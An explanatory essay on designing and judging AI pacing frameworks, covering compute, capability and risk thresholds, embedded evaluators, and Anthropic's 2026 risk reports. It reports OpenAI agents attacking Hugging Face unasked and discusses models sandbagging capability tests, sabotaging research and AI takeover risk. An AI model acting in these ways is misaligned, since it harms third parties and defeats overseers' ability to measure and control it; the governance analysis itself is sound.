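# How to evaluate an AI pacing framework: thresholds, evaluators, publication rights and evidence of a slowdown

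## What an AI pacing framework is and where the 2026 proposals came from

An AI pacing framework is a set of rules, voluntary or binding, for controlling how fast the most capable AI systems improve. The *frontier* is the set of most capable models in existence at a given time, including models the public cannot yet use. The *developers* are the companies that build them, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. People had suggested slowing AI since at least 2023, but the proposals that gave pacing its present meaning appeared in the nine weeks between an open letter from employees of AI companies on 28 July 2026 and an accord that President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September.

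### What counts as pacing

Let C(t) be the capability, on some agreed scale, of the best model in existence at time t, released or not. A pacing framework is meant to make C rise more slowly than it otherwise would. A pause is the limiting case, in which C stops rising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known advocate of pacing and does not want a pause. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

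Suppose a government requires every developer to wait six months between finishing a model and releasing it, but lets the developer keep improving the model and train its successor in the meantime. At time t, the public can then use C(t − 6 months). This is the original curve shifted six months later, and after the first six months it rises as steeply as before. The rule is not pacing, because it does not itself limit C. It may still be well worth having, since it gives testers time to find faults and owners of vulnerable computer systems time to repair them. It may even slow the frontier a little if lost sales leave developers with less money for chips.

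The distinction matters because people who endorse pacing sometimes mean a release delay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, the founder of the developer xAI, supported Amodei's essay but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. US officials had already imposed a release delay when they forced OpenAI to postpone the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026).

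A pre-release test helps decide whether one finished model is fit to release. It doesn't limit how soon the next model may follow, unless someone adds a rule that a failed test stops further training. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the government gets access 30 days before the public, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

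That leaves a company's own safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out extra safeguards the company must introduce as its models reach stated levels of capability and risk. Such a policy covers only the developer that wrote it, and that developer can change it. It also ties capability to safeguards rather than to time, so a developer that could build safeguards as fast as capabilities would never have to slow down. The policy can slow development only as a side effect, when the safeguards are late.

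### The five parts of a framework

A hypothetical agreement might bar each developer from starting a very large training run within six months of its last one. To work, it would need a rule with a threshold, an authority, a verifier, a disclosure rule and a measure of success. A framework can lack any one of these and still look complete, and the gap is often hard to see from outside.

A *threshold* is a stated level of a stated quantity that obliges someone to act once it is reached. Here it would be the size at which a run counts as "very large". If the agreement replaced that number with "developers shall take adequate time", no developer could ever breach it, even with its inspectors, committee and annual report still in place. Amodei uses the phrase "adequate time" when he explains what pacing requires of companies.

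The *authority* is whoever decides that a developer has crossed the threshold and orders the slowdown. Without one, the inspectors may clearly report a crossing and every developer may still carry on because each has decided that its own run is an exception.

The *verifier* is someone outside the developer who checks the facts. Even a framework with an exact threshold and a powerful regulator can rely entirely on figures that the developer supplies about itself. An outside person or body that assesses a developer's models or practices is usually called an *evaluator*, though many sources write "auditor" or "assessor".

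A *disclosure rule* specifies what the developer and the verifier must reveal, to whom and by when. If a contract forbids the verifier to speak, several people can know about a breach without it having any consequence. The rules themselves can also be kept private, which prevents outsiders from judging whether a company has followed them. In August 2026, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the US government was not publishing its rules for frontier models and that this displeased smaller developers.

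The *measure of success* is the part drafters can most easily forget, because the framework may run smoothly without it. Every developer in the imaginary agreement could comply, and the evaluators could confirm this and publish, while the frontier advances as fast as it would have anyway. Developers might have found ways to get more from smaller runs, or the work might have moved to a company that never signed. Detecting this requires comparing the actual pace with the *counterfactual pace*, the pace development would have had without the framework.

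Thresholds and measures of success both need a quantity, and three come up constantly in the debate.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

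The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need rather than the time the model takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

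### From the July letter to the White House accord

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from the title of the July letter. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". The word "automated" reflects their main worry, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, so that each advance speeds up the next. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer who follows the field on his blog, later recorded 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

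The letter is not binding. The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator thezvi strongly endorsed the request and also read it as a call to prepare the means of coordination now and decide later whether to use them. The signatories appealed to a government because of competition between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that agreed a slowdown might soon be necessary, though none could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but when all of them defect, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

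On 3 September, five state legislators, the lead sponsors of frontier safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they proposed that the developers negotiate the framework jointly and that third parties be able to verify it independently. They argued that AI was moving faster than governments could, but did not offer the framework as a substitute for legislation. Of the five parts, the statement requires a verifier and leaves the rest to negotiation. It does say that the cooperation could end once progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability, but not how to compare the two on a common scale. The statement did not commit anyone, including the legislators,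 to any action.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He then set out three steps:

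1. Each frontier company gives a team of *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company, "ongoing, employee-like access". They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. (A model is aligned to the extent that it pursues the aims its makers intend.)
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
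3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so far as that is possible.

Only Anthropic makes a commitment in the essay, and only to the step on embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged that his company would do the same. Neither company promised a ceiling on training compute, a minimum interval between models or any other limit on speed. Amodei presents the evaluators as a way to make a pacing commitment verifiable, and he puts the limits themselves in the step that needs other companies to agree. Until they do, the evaluators can check only the safety practices that each company has already adopted, which is useful but should not be counted as a slowdown.

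The White House accord of 29 September is one page long. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company agreed to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep the models from breaking into other systems. Each will have an internal team that checks the controls and will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems they identify. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility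 of turning the commitments into law.

None of those four undertakings concerns speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for external auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that it does not settle who chooses them or what standards they apply. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, so it is little more than "morally binding," as Trump described it. The reports go to the company's own board, and the undertakings do not provide for publication.

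In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. The accord is less demanding, however, since an external auditor who makes occasional visits would satisfy it. Amodei also outlined five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also provide for pacing itself and impose speed limits, which Amodei now called for by name, meant to keep recursive self-improvement from running in full.

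### Why some reject pacing and others want more

The most obvious objection to a slowdown is that, if AI brings large benefits, each year of delay withholds them from people who needed them that year. Amodei himself gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argues that the extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to show the kinds of deception and misbehaviour that researchers need to study. Today's models do show them, and he thinks another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. A reader who doubts that safety researchers would use the time well, or who thinks the risk is small to begin with, has no reason to accept the delay.

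Rivalry with China has been the most influential objection to pacing in Washington. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing, and he expected no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not get there first, but he draws a different conclusion because he believes the United States can keep its lead by other means. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) lists them: limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against rivals who train their own models on the outputs of American ones. His argument depends largely on how large the lead is and whether it would survive if only one side slowed down. The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the same package as an attempt to hold back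 China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

The charge of monopoly also arises within a single country. Competition law ordinarily exists to prevent an industry's leading firms from agreeing to limit how fast they improve their products, and a limit that binds every firm equally also tends to preserve their existing ranking. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions the motive, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Karpf calls the race a recipe for the worst outcomes, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

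Other critics find the proposals too weak. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the risk assessments and audits lack a means of enforcement, since it is unclear who audits, who decides what a report must contain, and what happens to a company that games the exercise. It adds that even the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

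Others want a moratorium instead. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for one on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The letter drew more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would carry on. That danger is a reason only against a unilateral pause, and thezvi observes that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

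## What a threshold can measure

A threshold combines a quantity, a level and a required action. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as its quantity and 10²⁵ FLOP as its level. A developer that exceeds this level must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but the rule doesn't limit how fast it can train models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

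A rule can also name a quantity and an action but leave the level vague. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. That version called for stronger safeguards once a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two honest testers could disagree about whether the same results showed significant help.

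Four tests help in choosing which quantity a threshold should measure. Someone must be able to observe the quantity in time to act. It should rise and fall with the risk. A developer should not be able to keep it low while the risk grows. And a given level should still indicate the same risk in a few years, when training methods have improved. None of the five quantities in current proposals passes all four tests.

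| Quantity | Observable in time | Tracks risk | Hard to game | Stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Loosely | Fairly, if runs cannot be split | No |
| Measured capability | Once there is a model to test | Better than compute | No | Mostly, with a fixed baseline |
| AI research speed-up | Late, and only as an estimate | For self-improvement only | No | Yes |
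| Age of models used in research | Yes | Indirectly | Depends on how the rule dates a model | Yes |
| Estimated risk | Yes, as a forecast | By definition | No | Yes |

### Training compute

Compute's main strength as a threshold measure is that developers can estimate it before training starts. They have to reserve chips for a large run, so they know roughly how many operations it will take. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that developers give governments this estimate in advance, along with the run's dates, a description of the data and the capability they expect. These details should be consistent, and a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions. Large runs are also hard to hide. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 ×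 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in a week would take about 530,000 chips.

The link to risk is looser. More compute generally makes a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, but each step has exceptions. The link also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a model that takes C₀ operations today will take

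C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

operations in t years. Let C₀ be 10²⁶ FLOP. If g is 3, the same model takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. If g is 6, it takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴. A law that applied only above 10²⁵ FLOP would stop catching that model after about 25 months in the slower case and after 15 in the faster one.

Nobody knows g precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates from data up to 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After two years, the model in the example could need anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range is too wide for a legislature to fix a schedule of reductions in advance.

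A fixed ceiling on training compute would still slow growth. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year (g = 3), the effective compute of the largest runs grows about twelvefold. Under a ceiling, only the threefold gain from efficiency would remain, which is a little under half of the growth counted in doublings, provided that researchers could keep finding efficiencies without ever larger experiments. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress altogether, so they add restrictions on research into algorithms.

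For these reasons Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. They also see reasons to raise a threshold over time. Experience may show that models above it are fairly harmless, and as chips get cheaper, smaller and smaller companies can train models that exceed it.

European law uses compute in roughly this way. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which triggers the duties described above. This classification also depends on a model's capabilities and reach, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose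 models.

The United States had a federal compute threshold for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists frontier safety among the subjects of pending bills and calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described guardrails as a task for the next Congress. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers of these models to publish a safety framework, including the capability thresholds they have chosen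 for themselves.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending federal bill, measures compute in dollars. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A dollar threshold goes out of date faster than a FLOP threshold. If computing became 30% cheaper in a year and algorithms became 3 times as efficient, $100 million would buy the equivalent of 4.3 times as much training. The revenue test would also miss unreleased models, because they earn nothing from customers. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, which began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI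 model.

### Measured capability and the research speed-up

Capability is a more direct measure of the danger, and most developers' own policies rely on it. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it examined, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The required action varies. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before deployment at its "High" level and during development at its "Critical" level. Only a requirement that applies during development can delay the next stage of training. Eight of the twelve policies set conditions for halting development.

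The main weakness of a capability threshold is that it can only be applied late. Testing requires a model, and by the time a half-trained model shows a worrying ability, the developer has already spent much of the training budget. Testing at intervals during training helps, provided that capability doesn't jump between tests.

The level also needs a baseline. OpenAI's "High" level for biological weapons compares what novices could do with a model's help to what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps small increases in risk from going uncounted. If testers compared each model with the best one already available, every model could add only a little, and the industry could pass the danger point without any model crossing the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a related problem. If the baseline includes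 what competitors are expected to release, each company can use its competitors' recklessness to justify its own.

For those who fear recursive self-improvement, the natural quantity to measure is the *AI research speed-up*, the factor by which AI use accelerates AI development. A company that achieves in six months what would otherwise have taken a year has a speed-up of 2. No frontier company runs a copy of itself without AI, so the pace without AI has to be estimated, and the company holds most of the evidence. Anthropic's threshold, a factor of 2, is already in dispute.

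Impressive gains on single tasks can mislead here. Let f be the share of the work that AI speeds up and k the factor by which it does so. If the remaining work has to wait its turn and goes no faster, the overall speed-up is

s = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

Suppose that programming takes half of the time and AI makes it 10 times as fast. Then s is about 1.8, and even instant programming would raise it only to 2. Staff surveyed about programming alone could report a tenfold gain at a company still below a threshold of 2. An estimate can also be too low if managers reorganise the work so that AI does more of it, which raises f and the ceiling on s.

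### The age of the models that do research

A regulator could avoid estimating the speed-up by restricting the AI systems that produce it. In August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter, *How to pace the US frontier* set out several tentative schemes for doing this. It came from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and is best known for scenarios of how AI might automate its own research. Under one scheme, companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. The quantity is the time since the model's training ended, the level is nine months, and the action is to keep newer models out of AI research.

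This may look like the release delay that shifts the curve of progress without flattening it. The difference is that a release delay holds back the public, while this one holds back the researchers. Take an extreme case, in which AI does all the research and progress is proportional to the capability of the AI that does it. Without the rule, with t in months,

dC/dt = a·C(t),

and capability grows exponentially at the rate a. With the rule, the research depends on what existed nine months ago:

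dC/dt = a·C(t − 9).

Growth then settles at a lower rate λ, which satisfies λ = a·e^(−9λ). If capability would have doubled every 12 months, it now doubles about every 17. If it would have doubled every 4 months, it now doubles about every 8.4. The rule therefore cuts the growth rate by about 30% in the first case and by more than half in the second. AI Futures Project counts this as one of the rule's advantages, because people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly can accept a rule they expect to have little effect. Real research also depends on people and chips, which the rule doesn't restrict, so it would slow progress less than in this example.

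The group gives two other reasons for it. For nine months after a model is completed, it could not sabotage AI research or quietly train its successor to share its aims. The public would also probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give everyone else time to react.

An age threshold needs no updating as algorithms improve. But it eventually allows even dangerous models to be used in research, and auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do so after some trial and error. A commenter on its post objected that capabilities would build up for months without real-world evidence of how well aligned the new models were, and that it is hard to define when training ends. The second problem could make the rule unworkable, because developers go on adjusting models long after the main training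 run. If every adjustment restarts the wait, a company that repairs a safety fault loses the use of its model for nine months. If none does, a company can keep training an old model until it matches a new one. A workable rule would need a compute threshold for how much later training a model may receive before it counts as new.

### Estimated risk

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. Other industries have had such thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

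A risk threshold should specify both the severity of a harm and its probability. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable" risk of disaster in the near future. The disaster would have to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The draft defines severity exactly but uses "foreseeable" instead of a probability, so lawyers could argue that a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance both qualify.

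In the scheme AI Futures considers ideal, outside assessors would estimate each company's contribution to existential risk, meaning here the chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% per company per month. AI Futures derives this figure from assumptions it calls highly uncertain. It assumes that there are three frontier companies and that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of a takeover. It also assumes that a good regime could cut this chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States.

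If each of n companies runs a risk r every month for m months, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(nm).

With three companies at 1%, P reaches about 30% after 12 months and 40% after 17, which explains how the paper's numbers fit together. With six companies, it passes 50% within the first year. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume the companies' risks are independent. If the companies share methods and would all fail in the same circumstances, three are little more dangerous than one, and the 12-month figure could be as low as 11%.

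Under any monthly cap, a slowdown also increases the total risk allowed, because it lengthens the dangerous period and each extra month brings its own allowance. If three companies used their full 1% every month for three years, P would be 66%, not far below the 75% assumed for going at full speed. To keep P at 40% over three years, the monthly cap would have to fall to about 0.5%. Koessler and colleagues argue more generally that a threshold for a shorter period should be stricter, because that period carries a smaller share of the total risk.

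The paper acknowledges that a 1% threshold is enormously high. Per hour, it is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. The paper still says companies might find the threshold extremely hard to meet.

An obvious objection is that no one can estimate such a risk to within a percentage point, so a cap of one percentage point is meaningless. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to count, that researchers do not understand well how AI systems work or why they fail, and that knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A year without harm would also do little to correct the estimates. With three companies, the chance of such a year would be 70% if the true risk were 1% per company per month, and 96% if it were 0.1%.

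AI Futures proposes that several assessors, each with employee-level access, estimate the risk, and that their estimates be combined in a weighted average with the same weights for every company. It does not claim that the result would be precise. It concedes that the scheme depends on competent assessors who can quantify risk accurately, and that METR's existing risk report on the developers contains no numerical risk estimates. Partly for this reason, it recommends starting with simpler rules, such as minimum shares of compute for purposes other than capability research.

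Averaging reduces the errors that differ between assessors, but not the errors they share. It also gives whoever picks the panel great power over the result. Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The equally weighted mean is 2.9%, nearly three times the 1% cap, although the median is exactly 1%. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the mean drops to 1.2%. A better defence of the scheme is that it may rank companies correctly even if its risk estimates are wrong. If the same people judge every company by the same method, a company that scores twice as high as its rival probably has something to fix. This is a stronger argument for publishing comparisons than for setting a legal limit.

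A company under such a cap also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the work between separate assessors so that no single one could steer the total. For example, one would judge whether a model would help someone plan a biological attack, and another whether it would help them acquire the materials. For now, they would use risk estimates only to help choose capability thresholds, not to settle decisions. They would work out which abilities would push the risk past an acceptable level under given safeguards, then test models for those abilities. This still involves guesswork, but it happens before anyone has a finished model to defend.

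### Hard cases

Suppose a developer completes a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under a limit of 10²⁶, and the model also tests below the capability limit. Two months later, the developer trains it further, using about 1% as much compute as the original run, and it easily crosses the capability limit. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, so the finished model may perform like one trained on 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The AI Act's preamble would count the later training, but the total would still be only 9.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler would leave such training out because it usually took very little compute and was hard to keep remeasuring. Their argument has weakened since 2024 because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run, but both ways of counting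 still miss improvements that take little compute.

A capability threshold can deal with this if it measures what the model can do after further training up to a stated cost, say 2% of the cost of the original run, rather than what it can do on the day of the test. Testers would then have to attempt that further training themselves. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's survey already include some form of commitment to test for a model's full capability.

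A model may also score badly on purpose. AI Futures Project expects that companies might train their models to underperform on tests of AI research, to avoid tighter limits. A model could conceivably do this without its makers' knowledge if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. A model that hides an ability in this way has crossed a threshold defined by the ability, though nobody knows it, but not one defined by the score. The rule should therefore refer to the ability and treat the score as evidence that other evidence can overturn.

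AI Futures Project proposes to train a suspect model briefly on the tested tasks, and to have AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that the company trained the model to fail. Brief training should restore a hidden ability much faster than it could create a new one. Testers may struggle to tell a hidden ability from one that took little training to add, but they would not have to under the wording suggested for the previous case, which counts both as crossings. AI Futures Project thinks this kind of deception can probably be detected, but it offers no experiment to support that, and a model might also resist the extra training. A compute threshold at least avoids this problem, because a model cannot reduce the number of operations used to train it.

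A developer can get around almost any threshold by splitting the work. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but none reaches a threshold of 10²⁶. This may be harmless if the models are separate, because ten mediocre models do not add up to one excellent one. It is less harmless if each model produces training data for the next. The AI Act's preamble partly covers this case by counting the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data. Capability tests have a similar weakness when they examine one model at a time, since agents working together can do things that one agent cannot, as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face did. These tests should cover the largest group of agents that the developer can run.

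Small risks add up. Ten models that each carry a 0.9% monthly risk together carry a monthly risk of about 8.6%, if the risks are independent. The AI Futures paper avoids this by capping risk per company rather than per model. However, a company that split into three would receive three allowances, and each new company at the frontier would add another. To limit the total risk, a regulator would have to set one allowance for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, cutting each company's share whenever another arrived.

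## Who sets a threshold and who decides it has been crossed

Every threshold involves four powers: writing it, measuring developers against it, declaring that a developer has crossed it, and changing it. A framework can give outsiders three of these powers and still leave the developer in control through the fourth. For example, a developer that can change the threshold can raise it whenever a model gets close, and one that only does the measuring can choose a test too crude to detect the ability in question.

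Anthropic and OpenAI each hold all four powers over their own safety policies. Outsiders have taken part mainly in the measuring, when a company has invited them.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's own shorter wording: "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

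This measure compares today's pace with a past one that the company can look up in its records, whereas the baseline for the AI research speed-up has to be estimated. The conditions also look fairly easy to meet, since an expected doubling is enough and AI need only be a plausible cause. But if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate. People could reasonably disagree about whether that counts, and Anthropic decides which reading is right.

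Reaching the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to slow down. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

In August, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Models scored so close to the maximum on its clearest tests that further improvement no longer showed.

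METR had access to a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

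The disagreement with Anthropic is narrower than it looks. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, in a separate assessment of Anthropic's pace published the same day, estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and so includes 2, which means that the estimate neither proves nor rules out a doubling. A threshold therefore needs a standard of proof as well as a level, because an estimate like this requires action from a company that must act unless it can rule out a crossing, but not from one that must act only once someone has proved a crossing.

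METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't determine for themselves whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that it already had. However, the assessment ran until October, while Anthropic's statement concerned its models in July, so Cotra and Anthropic could both be right.

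METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May, in a review of the company's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had argued in that report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

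As an invited reviewer in the May review, METR recommended larger surveys and indicators that would give earlier warning. It also wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. But Anthropic did not need METR's approval to reach its conclusion.

Sam McCandlish replied for Anthropic in November. He is a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He did not say whether the company had crossed its threshold. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*,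 2026).

Anthropic had been more forthcoming with investors. Cotra reports that in the filing for its stock-market listing that same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so a company has a strong reason to disclose a crossing it thinks is close.

### Declaring a crossing and changing the rule

In September 2026, OpenAI classed its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its policy, and then released it with restrictions. In July 2025, it had treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. When Anthropic was unsure whether a threshold had been crossed in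 August, it did not treat it as crossed.

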